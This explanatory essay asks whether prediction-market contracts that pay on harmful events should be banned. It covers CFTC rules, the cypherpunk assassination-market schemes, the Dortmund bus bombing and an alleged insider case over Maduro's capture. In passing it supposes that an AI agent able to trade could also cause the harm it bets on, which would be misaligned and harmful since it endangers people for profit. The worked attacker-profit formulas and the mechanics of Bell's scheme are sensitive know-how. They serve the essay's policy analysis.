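# Should markets that reward harmful events be banned now that AI agents can cause them?

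## What is a contract on a harmful event, and what would banning it mean?

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events. An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. Most of the money is bet on sport, but some contracts, called harmful-event contracts here, pay out when people, property or systems come to harm, such as when a ruler dies or a fire spreads through a suburb. Anyone who holds one gains from the harm. In 2010 the US Congress gave the federal regulator the power to bar some of these contracts under a provision that lawyers call the Special Rule, and people have argued ever since about how far that power should go. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using software, accounts, money or other people. They complicate the argument because an agent that can trade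 on an event may also be able to cause it.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. On December 4, 2026, it approved a new rule on event contracts.

### A contract at 4 cents

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if a particular card-payment network goes down for six hours or more before March 31, and the contract trades at 4 cents. A trader who expects an outage buys 1,000 "Yes" contracts for $40. Someone must take the other side by buying 1,000 "No" contracts at 96 cents each, for $960. The combined $1,000 stays in reserve until settlement, when the outcome is decided and the winner is paid. If the outage happens, the Yes buyer collects the $1,000, for a profit of $960. If it doesn't, the No buyer collects the $1,000, for a profit of $40.

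The price can be read as a probability because traders expect to profit whenever it differs from their own estimate of the chance. If the true chance of the outage is *p*, a Yes contract is worth *p* × $1 on average, so a buyer at 4 cents breaks even on average only when *p* is 4%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% expects to gain 6 cents on each Yes contract. Someone who puts it at 1% expects to gain 3 cents on each No contract, which costs 96 cents and is worth 99 by their estimate. Buying Yes pushes the price up and buying No pushes it down, until neither side wants to trade any more. The Congressional Research Service gives this standard reading in *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), where a Yes price of 60 cents suggests a 60% chance.

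A contract's price is only a rough guide to the event's probability, and probably roughest for low-priced contracts, which contracts on rare disasters would normally be. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, told Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, that small traders tend to overprice longshots and that some institutions make money by trading against them. A price of 4 cents may therefore mean a probability below 4%. In Northeastern University's *Elections, death, war*, Chad Lee-Stronach, a philosopher who studies risk, objects more generally that rich traders move prices more than equally confident poor ones, and that traders who can see the price often follow it instead of their own judgment. Lee-Stronach concludes that these markets fail the conditions under which crowds are wise. That seems too strong, since when a rich trader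 pushes a price far from the real odds, others can profit by pushing it back. But this correction requires other traders who know better and have money to spend, and an obscure contract may not have any.

Another trader sells the 4-cent contract. A bookmaker sets and adjusts odds, but according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the proposal behind the new rule, prices on a prediction market come from traders' own buying and selling. Some of those traders are professionals. Besides the institutions that bet against longshots, Zitzewitz described firms that quote prices for both buying and selling and try to keep their books balanced, and others that take the opposite side of parlays, which are single bets on several outcomes at once.

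A contract's terms need to fix the deadline, the threshold and the source of the facts used to settle it. "Down" is ambiguous for a payment network, since half the cards might work, or one country might lose service while another keeps it. In its June proposal, the CFTC counted a lack of clear and objective criteria against a contract. A separate rule that it issued on November 23, 2026 will require exchanges to report each contract's outcome, and the exact data source used to determine it, by noon on the next business day, according to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, an investor newsletter.

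Traders can sell before settlement, however. If a rumor of technical trouble raises the price from 4 cents to 20, the trader who paid $40 can sell for $200, whether or not the network ever fails.

### What the trading is supposed to be for

US law treats derivatives trading as more than gambling because it is supposed to serve two public purposes. One is hedging, which means taking a position that pays out when one's business loses money. An airline worried about rising jet fuel prices can fix its price in advance. A chain of shops that would lose $100,000 in a six-hour payment outage could buy 100,000 of the 4-cent contracts for $4,000, and the payout would cover the loss. Insurance serves much the same purpose, but people who own no shops can also buy these contracts.

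The other purpose is price discovery. Trading turns scattered knowledge into one public number that people can use even if they never trade, such as a price for wheat or a probability for an event contract. Before 2000 an exchange had to show that a contract would be used for hedging or for setting prices on more than an occasional basis. In June 2026 the CFTC took a broader view, proposing that a contract might also serve the public by producing "economically useful or otherwise meaningful information". Its example was a contract on a sports team, whose price might help local hotels and restaurants plan.

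Some of the trading is hedging, but the available figures do not show how much. In April 2026 a Houston environmental hedge fund used a contract on California's carbon allowance auction, and the broker who arranged it told Chernikova that every trade the firm had brokered on the exchange Kalshi was a true hedge. The broker's firm had about five active trading parties, and it generally does not know its clients' other positions, so it cannot say how much the hedges saved them. Institutions traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October 2026, up from $622.7 million in April, but that total includes funds that are testing models or betting against amateurs. Across all traders, sports contracts and combinations made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%.

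### Registered exchanges and offshore platforms

A platform that offers event contracts to the American public must register with the CFTC as a designated contract market, the legal name for a regulated derivatives exchange. Such exchanges have listed event contracts since the 1990s, at first on things like insured property losses, bankruptcies and rainfall. The Congressional Research Service reports that they added an average of five event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020. They added 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025.

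They could grow that fast because of self-certification. Until 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval before it listed a new contract. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act removed that requirement, and an exchange may now state that a contract complies with the law and list it without review, though it can still ask for approval. The arrangement has come under strain as listings multiply. During 2026 the agency twice told exchanges to stop filing broad, template-style certifications, according to CoinMarketCap's *CFTC Warns Prediction Markets Second Time on Broad Contract Filings* (2026).

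Offshore platforms operate without registration, often on a blockchain, where traders appear as digital wallets. Polymarket, the best known, runs an international platform of this kind and a separate American venue, Polymarket US. The separation between offshore and registered markets is imperfect. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) noted a report that the CFTC had reopened an investigation into American users' access to Polymarket.

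Trading on prediction markets has grown rapidly. The CFTC put the total for all its registered prediction markets at just over $25 billion in 2025. Gayed, using data from the tracking site DeFi Rate, gives $120.73 billion for the United States in October 2026 alone, including $98.15 billion on Kalshi and $14.77 billion on Polymarket US. Gayed's investor newsletter is a weak source, and its count may not match the CFTC's method, but other tallies also suggest rapid growth. Gouker reports about $142 billion for Kalshi in the third quarter, including some $68 billion in parlays. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026) counted $19.46 billion in a single September week across Kalshi and both Polymarket venues.

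These totals probably exaggerate the money at stake. Chernikova's breakdown of Kalshi's volume uses face value, so a contract bought for 4 cents counts as a dollar, and the larger totals may well do the same. Sport also drives much of the growth. Radde (2026) found in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* that it was the main reason trading on Kalshi and Polymarket doubled between May and July 2026.

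### Which contracts count as harmful

The clearest case is a contract on the death of a named person. Traders staked millions of dollars on the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who died in February 2026 in the US-led attacks on the country. Contracts on war and military attack draw far more. Polymarket's question "Will the US strike Iran?" drew $252.7 million in February across 23 versions with different dates, from 45,638 wallets, or roughly $5,500 each, according to figures from the analysis firm TRM Labs cited by the crypto news site HODL FM (2026). Traders also bet on whether American forces would capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, as they did in January.

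Contracts on crime vary more in how easily one person could change the outcome. One robber could decide a bet on whether a particular bank will be robbed this month, but no single burglar could shift next year's burglary rate in a large city by much. The CFTC made this distinction in its June proposal, where it was far more willing to accept contracts on crime rates over a wide area and a long period. It also listed contracts on players' injuries among the bets it would probably refuse in sports, the most popular part of the market. People bet on disasters too. In 2025, Polymarket users spent more than $1 million on contracts about the Palisades wildfires in Los Angeles.

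Harmful events also include AI incidents and outages of computer networks, power grids or payment systems. In an AI incident, an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or fails in a way that people report as an incident. A contract might pay if a named company's model leaks customer data before a certain date. Neither outages nor AI incidents have to involve violence or a culprit. A payment network can go down because a gang attacked it or because an engineer installed a bad update, and the 4-cent contract pays $1 either way.

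All of these contracts pay on the harm itself, but others pay on a consequence of it. Richard Daynard, a law professor at Northeastern, suggests that a trucking company might buy contracts on war, since war in an oil region tends to raise the price of fuel. The company could instead buy a contract that pays if diesel passes a certain price. That would cover the loss it fears, whatever the cause, and would pay nothing for a war that left fuel cheap. Someone who knew a war was coming could profit from either contract, but the diesel contract is a less certain bet because many other things affect the price.

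Under the new CFTC rule, a contract "involves" war or another listed subject only when an event in that activity determines how the contract settles, as Gayed (2026) explains in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. A contract on the oil price therefore does not involve war, even if a war sends oil to $150 a barrel, because it settles on the price.

Some contracts fall between the two, because whether they pay on a harm can depend on a clause that few traders read. In March 2026, one of the busiest contracts on Polymarket was on whether Benjamin Netanyahu would still be Israel's prime minister at the end of the year. The question is about politics, but unless the terms made an exception for death, an assassination could settle it as surely as a vote in parliament.

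### What a ban could be

People who call for a ban do not all want the same law. The bluntest version forbids all contracts on a subject. The CFTC wrote such a ban in 2011. Its Rule 40.11 prohibited registered exchanges from listing any contract that involved, related to or referenced terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. In May 2024 the agency proposed to spell out that all contracts involving these subjects were against the public interest, but it withdrew the proposal in February 2026. A ban by subject stops a contract before anyone has traded it, and nobody has to weigh the contract's merits. The difficulty is in defining the subjects. For example, it is unclear whether a contract on outages counts as a contract on unlawful activity if hackers might cause the outage.

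Case-by-case refusal allows contracts on a subject but lets the regulator reject particular ones. The rule that the CFTC approved on December 4 takes this approach, subjecting contracts on listed subjects to a public-interest review rather than an automatic prohibition. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, and the 2011 wording applies until then. Because exchanges certify their own contracts, refusal can come late. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) observed of the June proposal that a contract could already be trading by the time the agency rejected it. In January 2025 the CFTC opened a review of two sports contracts and asked the exchange to suspend trading during the review. The exchange declined, and the agency never acted to bar the contracts. Refusal also depends on the regulator's willingness to use it, and as of June 2026 the CFTC's current leadership had not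 opened any such review.

Bans also differ in whom they apply to. A ban on listing applies to the exchange. Both the 2011 rule and the new one are bans of this kind, and they govern what registered exchanges may offer, so they don't reach offshore platforms. A ban on trading would apply to the buyer and the seller wherever the platform was, so an American who used a blockchain wallet to buy a contract on a foreign leader's death would break the law. Such a ban would cover far more of the trade in contracts on harmful events, but it would be much harder to enforce against people whom the authorities know only by their wallets.

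Finally, a platform can impose a ban on itself. Kalshi says it does not list contracts on war, death, assassination, kidnapping, terrorism or other violent events. Kalshi handles about four-fifths of American volume, so its choice matters more than most laws would, but it did not stop betting on Khamenei and Iran at Polymarket. A platform can also change its own rule at any time, and Kalshi's list does not include network outages or failures of AI systems.

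## How could a bet pay someone to cause harm?

The fear that a bet on a death could pay for a killing predates today's platforms. It took shape in the 1990s on the cypherpunks mailing list, where programmers and activists discussed how encryption might free people from governments. In 1994 the retired Intel engineer Tim May published a manifesto that named assassination markets among the likely results of truly anonymous digital cash, as Reason's *Markets in Assassination?* (2018) recounts. An assassination market takes bets on when a named person will die, so a killer can profit by betting before acting. May listed such markets alongside bribery, illegal gambling and the sale of military secrets, and said he would "not be sorry" to see people use them against most members of Congress.

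### A prize for guessing a date

Jim Bell, an MIT-educated anarchist, turned the idea into a detailed scheme. His *Assassination Politics 9!* (1996) dates his interest in it to about a year earlier. His fuller essay, *Assassination Politics* (1997), describes an organization that collects money from the public and pays it to whoever correctly "predicts" the day a named official will die.

The money would come from many small, anonymous gifts. Bell calculated that if one American in a thousand gave $1 toward a particular name, the prize would reach about $250,000. The organization would publish the running total beside each name, so anyone could see how much a correct prediction would pay. No donor would have to meet or hire anyone.

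Anyone who wanted the prize would then submit an encrypted name and date, which the organization could not read, along with a nonrefundable stake to deter random guesses. Bell gave the example of a 50-year-old official with 30 years, or about 10,000 days, left to live. A random date would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so a $25 stake on a $250,000 prize would let random guessers break even on average. Bell suggested a stake about ten times higher. At $250, a random guesser would lose $225 on average, but someone who planned to kill the official on a chosen day would have a very good chance of winning $250,000.

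If the official died on that day, the winner would send the key to decrypt the prediction. Everyone could then verify that the prediction was made before the death, and the organization would pay the winner in untraceable digital cash. The prize is officially for predicting the date, but the person best able to predict it is someone who plans to kill the official.

### Why Bell thought no donor would be guilty

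Bell claimed that probably nobody except the killer would break the law, because each participant would know so little. A donor offers a gift for correctly predicting the date of the official's death, and owes it even if the official dies in a car crash. The organization can't read the prediction until after the death, and even then it can't tell whether the winner was a murderer or a lucky guesser. Bell also responded to two charges raised by critics. Conspiracy requires at least two people to agree to commit a crime, and nobody in this scheme makes such an agreement. Misprision of felony, the crime of concealing someone else's felony, requires full knowledge of the crime and some step to hide it. The organization would have no such knowledge and would publish all its correspondence.

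This argument overlooks that donors would know what their money was for, even if they did not know who the killer was or when the killer would strike. Bell's essay describes the donations as a way to "purchase" an official's death, and a prosecutor could read that passage to a jury. Besides conspiracy and misprision, solicitation is a relevant crime. It means urging or inducing someone else to commit a crime, and it does not require the other person to agree. Bell may have had doubts too, because the essay goes on to say that illegality would hardly matter. It says that the organization could operate across borders, and that no prosecutor would dare to bring a case because donors could add the prosecutor's name to the list.

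Jeffrey Gordon, an Internal Revenue Service inspector, called Bell's essay "an illegal scheme" in an affidavit and concluded that Bell planned to overthrow the government, according to *Jim Bell article excerpt* (1998), a post on the cypherpunks list.

Other readers worried about innocent people. Bell replied that donors would prefer an organization that accepted only the names of people who had violated others' rights. Someone with a private grudge would have to go to a less scrupulous organization and pay the whole cost, perhaps $10,000 to $20,000, so few would bother. This protects people who have few enemies, but not someone whom thousands of people hate for bad reasons. In a March 1996 reply to the list, Bell did not deny that a group with other aims, such as anti-abortion activists, might run its own version.

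### The attempts of 2013 and 2018

In 2013 someone using the pseudonym Kuwabatake Sanjuro opened a website called Assassination Market, which collected bitcoin bounties on government officials. The site used Tor, software that hides its users' locations, according to *"Dark Web" Site Aims to Finance Assassinations* (2013), a report by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. The largest bounty was on Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. Reason magazine valued it at just over $1 million at the bitcoin price of July 2018.

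Unlike Bell, the site's founder treated a correct prediction of the date as proof that the predictor was the killer, who would then collect the money, according to Euronews' *Bitcoin assassination market targets include Bernanke and Obama* (2013). This gives up Bell's legal defense, because a donor who means to pay only a proven killer can hardly claim to be rewarding a lucky guess.

Augur, a more general platform launched in July 2018, is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that lets anyone open a prediction market without a company's permission. Its white paper, *Augur* (2015), presented this as a way to avoid relying on a central operator, who might steal traders' money or settle contracts wrongly. Instead, users called reporters vote on what happened. *The First Augur Assassination Markets Have Arrived* (Floyd, 2018) reported that within two weeks of the launch people were betting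 on the deaths of politicians, entrepreneurs and celebrities. The terms of one contract read "Killed, not die of natural causes or accidents." Other contracts were bets on whether Senator John McCain and the actress Betty White would survive until 2019, according to CryptoSlate.

Nobody could easily remove these contracts. Augur's developers had kept a switch that could shut the network down, but they gave it up on July 23. Gerard, a blogger critical of cryptocurrency, thought they wanted deniability. Augur's reporters could still rule a contract unethical and therefore invalid. The contracts involved very little money. Those on President Trump's death drew about $23,500 in Augur's first month, and Reason traced the scare over them to one person who had apparently placed a bet as a joke.

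No killing is known to have resulted from these schemes. Bloomberg Opinion's *Next on the Blockchain* (2018) reported that people had launched versions of Bell's idea several times on the dark web, but that it was unclear whether any had led to an assassination. Reason pointed out that three of the officials on the 2013 list, Bernanke, Barack Obama and the intelligence chief Keith Alexander, were still alive five years later. The schemes hide the winner's identity, so a payment to a killer might never come to light, but the death of such a prominent official would. However, these officials were among the best-guarded people in the world, so we can learn little from their survival about what a bounty would do to someone without bodyguards.

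### From donations to contracts

An ordinary event contract can create the same reward without any donors. Vice (2018) gives the example of a market on whether a healthy governor will die that year. Almost everyone bets that the governor will live, so someone who bets heavily on death and then murders the governor collects the other bettors' money.

Suppose 5,000 people each buy 100 "No" contracts at 90 cents. Each pays $90 for a likely profit of $10, and most of them wish the governor no harm. If the governor dies, their combined $450,000 goes to whoever holds the other side. Someone who wants the governor dead can also add to this reward by buying No contracts in the hope of losing, and to others this looks like an ordinary bet that the governor will live.

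A contract can pay out on a death without mentioning death. When rumors about Trump's health spread in 2025, traders turned to contracts that would pay if he left office for any reason. White (2025) reported in a technology newsletter that Trump's odds in a Polymarket contract on the first leader to lose power in 2025 rose from around 5% to as high as 8.6%. The odds on a Kalshi contract that would pay if J. D. Vance ceased to be vice president, as he would on becoming president, rose from around 6% to above 15%.

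### When does causing the event pay?

Suppose someone buys *q* Yes contracts at an average price of *p* dollars and can then bring about the event with probability *r*. The contracts cost *qp* and pay *q* dollars if the event happens, so they return *qr* on average. Acting costs *c*, for tools, travel, time or hired help. It also carries an expected penalty *F*, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by how much the punishment would cost the person, in dollars. Causing the event pays on average if

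*q*(*r* − *p*) > *c* + *F*

In an invented case, an attacker buys 500,000 contracts at an average of 10 cents and has a 90% chance of causing the event, with $150,000 in costs and an expected penalty of $200,000. The contracts cost $50,000 and return $450,000 on average, for a trading gain of $400,000. After the $350,000 in costs and penalty, the expected profit is $50,000. With only 25,000 contracts, the trading gain falls to $20,000 while the costs and penalty stay the same, so the attacker can expect to lose $330,000. Breaking even takes 437,500 contracts.

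Bell's scheme fits the same formula. A $250 stake on a $250,000 prize is like buying 250,000 contracts at a tenth of a cent each. With the same chance of success, costs and penalty, a killer would lose about $125,000 on average. But if anonymity cut the expected penalty to zero, the killer would gain about $75,000, which is why so much of Bell's essay is about encryption.

The formula assumes that the attacker starts from nothing. Someone who already holds contracts has already paid for them, so their gain from acting depends on the chance that the event would have happened anyway, not on the current price. If contracts cost 10 cents but the event's true chance is 6%, a person holding 500,000 contracts gains $420,000 on average by acting, instead of the $400,000 a new buyer would gain. The difference is small, but an engineer who made an innocent bet on an outage could later be tempted to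 cause one.

The formula also gives only the average profit. In the invented case, the attacker fails one time in ten and then loses both the $50,000 stake and the cost of the attempt. Most people would want a much larger expected profit before taking that risk. But someone who wants to do the harm anyway might accept a loss, and the contract would then subsidize the attempt.

### Why it is hard to buy enough

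The hardest number to reach is usually *q*, because every Yes contract needs a seller. In a thin market, one with few traders and little money, sellers offer a small number of contracts near the current price and ask more for the rest. Suppose the attacker finds 50,000 contracts on offer at 5 cents, 50,000 at 10 cents, 100,000 at 20 cents, 100,000 at 40 cents and 200,000 at 60 cents. Buying all 500,000 costs $187,500, an average of 37.5 cents each. The trading gain is now $262,500, and the attack loses $87,500. With the other numbers unchanged, the plan loses money once the average price passes 20 cents.

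Buying slowly helps an attacker only partly. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers placed trades in 817 markets to see how long the effect on prices would last. Some of the effect was still visible 60 days later, and markets with more traders and more trading were harder to move. An attacker who buys slowly in a thin market may therefore still pay higher prices because of earlier purchases. The rising price is also public, and Reason pointed out that a target can see the odds and take precautions, which lowers *r* and probably raises *c*.

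These limits are weaker than they were in 2018, when Augur's contracts on Trump's death drew about $23,500 in a month. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that some newer platforms let eligible traders hold positions worth several million dollars in a single contract. But the $252.7 million that Polymarket's Iran contracts drew in February is the total of all trades, and the contracts on sale at 10 cents at any one moment would be a small fraction of that. The busiest markets also tend to be on events such as wars and elections, which hardly anyone can cause alone. An attacker therefore needs a contract that draws a lot of money but whose outcome one person can still decide. A contract on the death of a famous person may be the clearest example.

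### When traders on both sides can act

The formula describes one attacker in a market where nobody else tries to affect the event. But people who bet against an event might also work to prevent it, and the two efforts might cancel out. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models this with employees who bet on whether their company's project will meet its deadline. The employees begin with different opinions, dislike risk and can each work to raise or lower the project's chances. Each additional bit of effort is harder than the last, and raising the chances is as hard as lowering them.

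In the model, holders of Yes contracts work for the event and holders of No contracts work against it, but their efforts cancel only when the price is 50 cents. For each trader, the cost of a little more effort ends up equal to (π − *p*)/*A*, where π is the trader's own estimate of the event's probability, *p* is the price and *A* measures dislike of risk. Traders therefore push harder the further their estimate is from the price. Suppose one trader ends up thinking the chance is 20% and another, equally averse to risk, thinks it is 1%. The model puts the price at about 4.8 cents. The optimist is 15 points above it and the pessimist is less than 4 points below it, so the optimist's incentive to act is about four times as strong.

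Together, two such traders raise the chance of any event priced below 50 cents and lower the chance of any event priced above that. Most harmful events are unlikely, so according to this model, betting on them makes them somewhat more likely, even when people who oppose those events are free to resist.

The model assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which Ottaviani and Sørensen admit may be unrealistic and which is plainly false in a thin market. It also assumes that preventing an event is as hard as causing it. Cutting one cable is far easier than guarding every cable in a city, so the model probably understates the risk of harmful events. Omitting criminal penalties has the opposite effect, since few people would risk prison for a sum that might tempt them to delay a project at the office.

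*Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) examines what happens when the people who decide an outcome can also trade on it. In its model, two people, Alice and Bob, each have some private information. Alice trades first, knowing how likely Bob is to trade after her. An automated market maker, a program that always offers a price, takes the other side of their trades. Alice and Bob then both vote, and the average of their votes decides what the contract pays. If Bob stays out of the market, he votes honestly.

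If Bob is likely enough to trade, he and Alice collude without talking to each other. Under one common pricing rule, Alice moves the price to 80 cents, Bob sees this and moves it to $1, and both vote to make the outcome come true. Alice gets about 68% of the market maker's money and Bob gets about 32%. The final price is perfectly accurate, but it gives no information about how the vote would have gone without the market. If Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice does better by estimating the outcome, and the price becomes informative again. In one example, Alice does better by colluding unless the chance that Bob stays out is above about 95%.

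In this model, two people control the whole outcome, voting either way takes no money or effort, and nobody punishes them. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014), which presents an earlier version, allowed one person to have more control than the other but solved only the equal case. The 2016 paper sketches a version with additional honest voters, which produces the same two kinds of result. The model is very different from a murder, which is difficult and illegal. It is closer to Augur, as Chakraborty and Das observe, because Augur's reporters vote on what happened and can also bet on it. The risk there is settlement tampering, which means falsifying the report that decides the payout without changing the event itself.

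*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) shows that forecasters can be paid in ways that never reward them for making things worse. In the worst case, though, the extra cost compared with a method that ignores the problem grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. This is roughly because any forecaster might be the saboteur, so whoever pays for the forecast has to give all of them a stake in the good outcome. For example, a company could promise each employee a bonus if a project finishes on time, but with 1,000 employees it would pay the bonus 1,000 times.

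Shi and his colleagues found a similar cost when forecasters could take only a limited set of actions. An exchange is in a worse position than the company because no principal pays for the forecasts. Traders pay each other, so anyone who holds a contract on a harmful event gains if the harm occurs.

### Would an attacker earn more elsewhere?

The strongest reply to the assassination-market argument is that an attacker who wants money has better options. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and an early advocate of prediction markets, made this case in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). Someone who planned to poison a company's products or burn down its factory could first bet against its shares, yet Hanson knew of no one who had profited from such sabotage. If it is rare in stock markets, it should be even rarer in prediction markets, where far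 less money changes hands. Bloomberg Opinion adds that a large stock market hides an attacker's trades, and that lies can move prices without hurting anyone. In 2013 a false report of an explosion at the White House, posted from a hijacked Associated Press account, briefly cut the value of the stock market by more than $130 billion.

Hanson also explained why sabotage is rare. People with money to bet and people with the skill to do damage struggle to find each other, because each approach to a stranger risks exposure. A single person or an AI agent that could both trade and do the damage would not have this problem. Share prices also move for many other reasons, so a saboteur would need to commit a series of acts to be reasonably sure of a profit.

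An event contract removes that last obstacle, since it pays on the event alone and a single act is enough. It also takes less capital than betting against a company's shares. If an outage would cut the share price by 5%, an attacker with a 90% chance of success would have to bet against about $8.9 million of shares to expect a gain of $400,000. In the invented case above, $50,000 of event contracts gave the same expected gain. Stock options narrow the gap, because they let a trader bet on a fall in the share price for a small payment up front, but Hanson's reply still applies best to rich attackers. For someone with $50,000, the main difficulty is finding 500,000 contracts for sale at 10 cents.

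Some evidence suggests that people profit from harm through the stock market. Mitts and Talley (2019), in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, point out that trading in a hacked company's securities is far safer than selling the stolen data, which is almost always a crime. An earlier version, Talley (2018), compared options trading in companies that were about to announce a breach with trading in similar companies that had not been breached. Trading was abnormally heavy in the hacked companies, which suggests that some people learn of breaches early and profit from them, though it does not show that the traders were the hackers. This finding supports the claim that attackers have other ways to make money, but weakens the claim that hardly anyone uses them.

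The reply also assumes that an attacker must choose one source of income. A hacker who takes down a payment network could demand a ransom, bet against the company's shares and hold event contracts as well, without raising the cost of the attack. Suppose that the costs and expected penalty are again $350,000, and that the ransom and the bet against the shares bring in $340,000 on average. The attack would then lose $10,000 on average. At 10 cents each, 12,500 event contracts would close the gap for an outlay of $1,250, and even a thin market might supply that many. If the other two schemes brought in $400,000, the attack would be profitable without any contracts. A small market therefore matters mainly for attacks that are already close to profitable.

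A local official's death or a fire in a public park might not move any stock, so an event contract could be the only financial bet available. In *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects a substantial risk of sabotage only for events that are much easier to influence than the value of a company's stock. Many harmful events are that easy to influence, since almost anyone can start a fire. The remaining protection is that a saboteur can win only the small amount of money on the other side of the bet, and that amount rises as the markets grow.

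## Has anyone caused harm to win a bet or a trade?

At least one man has, although he bet on a share price and not through an event contract. In April 2017 he bombed a German football club's team bus after buying options that would gain value if the club's shares fell. This is outcome manipulation, which means causing or preventing an event to win money on it. The best-documented cases from prediction markets instead involve informed trading, in which people trade on private knowledge of an event that they did not cause for the sake of the bet, or settlement tampering, in which they falsify the reported result.

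### The Dortmund bombing

On April 11, 2017, Sergej W., a Russian-born electrician, bought put options on Borussia Dortmund's shares and detonated three bombs as the team's bus set off for a Champions League match against AS Monaco. A put option is a right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it becomes more valuable as the share price falls. The judge at his trial said he had decided on the attack in October 2016. He stayed at the team's hotel and insisted on a room with a window at the front. DW's *Dortmund's Tuchel hails arrest of bomb attack suspect* reported that the bombs were in a hedge and that he allegedly triggered them from a hotel room overlooking the route. The blasts injured the defender Marc Bartra and left a police officer with hearing loss.

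The Local's *Dortmund team-bus bomber given 14-year jail sentence* puts the bomber's stake at about €26,000, while the broadcaster UATV gives about €44,000. He allegedly borrowed money to pay for it, according to theScore's *Borussia Dortmund bus bomber given 14-year jail sentence*. Prosecutors said he hoped to gain half a million euros, between 11 and 19 times the stake. An event contract that costs between 5 and 8 cents offers similar odds.

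The bet failed because the shares rose after the attack. Sergej W. had written fake letters in which Belgian Islamists claimed responsibility, but he drew attention to himself after the blasts, when he reportedly walked calmly into the hotel restaurant and ordered a steak. Police arrested him ten days later.

In November 2018, after an 11-month trial, a Dortmund court convicted the attacker of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to DW's *BVB bus attacker handed 14-year sentence* (2018). Prosecutors had asked for a life sentence. He admitted that he had built and set off the bombs to bring down the share price, but said he had meant only to frighten people. A physics expert testified that a layman could not control the force of such bombs, and the judge concluded that he had expected people to die. The evidence of a financial motive is very strong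 because it includes his confession.

The share price moved against the attacker, which fits Hanson's point that many things affect a share price. A contract on whether someone would attack a German football team would have paid in full. But the formula for when causing an event pays assumes that the attacker judges the odds correctly, and this case shows that he may not. Sergej W. risked borrowed money and many years in prison on a fall in price that never came. Someone that reckless might attack even when the expected profit is negative, so a market that looks too small to reward an attack may still lead to one.

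Ordinary put options offered a reward for causing harm in Dortmund, although *The last trade*, an opinion article in The Online Citizen, describes contracts that reward people for influencing catastrophes as "something with no precedent in financial history". Event contracts add a far wider range of harms to bet on.

### A soldier's bets on Maduro

On April 23, 2026, the CFTC brought its first insider-trading case over event contracts, against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant. Federal prosecutors unsealed criminal charges the same day. The CFTC and the prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, and used classified information to bet on it.

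According to the CFTC (2026), Van Dyke bought more than 436,000 Yes contracts on "Maduro Out by January 31, 2026?" on Polymarket between December 30 and January 2. US forces seized Maduro before dawn on January 3, and Van Dyke allegedly made more than $404,000 on them, which implies he paid an average of about 7 cents per contract. The criminal indictment covers about 13 bets on several Venezuela contracts, with $33,034 staked and $409,881 in profit, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*.

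The size of the position matters as much as the profit. The hypothetical attacker in the previous section needed 437,500 contracts at 10 cents to break even. If the allegations are right, one man bought almost that many in four days, at a lower price. At 7 cents, the hypothetical attacker's crime would have been slightly profitable. Evidently, it was easy to find sellers for a contract on a famous politician.

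The trades are well documented, but the two sides dispute what Van Dyke knew. Polymarket flagged the activity and reported it to the government, according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026). Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and the trial opened in New York on December 8, 2026. The defense told jurors that he used no nonpublic information and that nobody had yet ordered Maduro's capture when he placed the bets. Prosecutors say he sent most of the proceeds to a foreign cryptocurrency vault and then asked Polymarket to delete the account, falsely claiming to have lost access to the email address. If true, this suggests he wanted to hide the trades, but it doesn't settle how much he knew when he made them.

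The charges against Van Dyke describe informed trading, and a sergeant could not have ordered the capture of a foreign leader. But he was more than an observer. A soldier who stands to win $400,000 if a raid happens by the end of the month has a reason to play down doubts about the plan or to call bad weather good enough. The charges do not accuse Van Dyke of this, but the CFTC says his trading put American service members' lives in danger. For example, heavy buying of "Maduro Out" contracts could raise the price, which is visible to Maduro's guards as well as to other traders.

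### Well-timed bets on Iran

The evidence for other suspicious trades is statistical, and no trader has been named. In April 2026 the Associated Press reported that a group of new Polymarket accounts had made hundreds of thousands of dollars with precise bets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran on April 7. The White House warned its staff the same day against trading on private information, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A month later the analytics firm Bubblemaps identified nine linked accounts that had made more than $2.4 million from bets on American military action against Iran. The accounts had won 98% of more than 80 bets, many at long odds, according to The Online Citizen.

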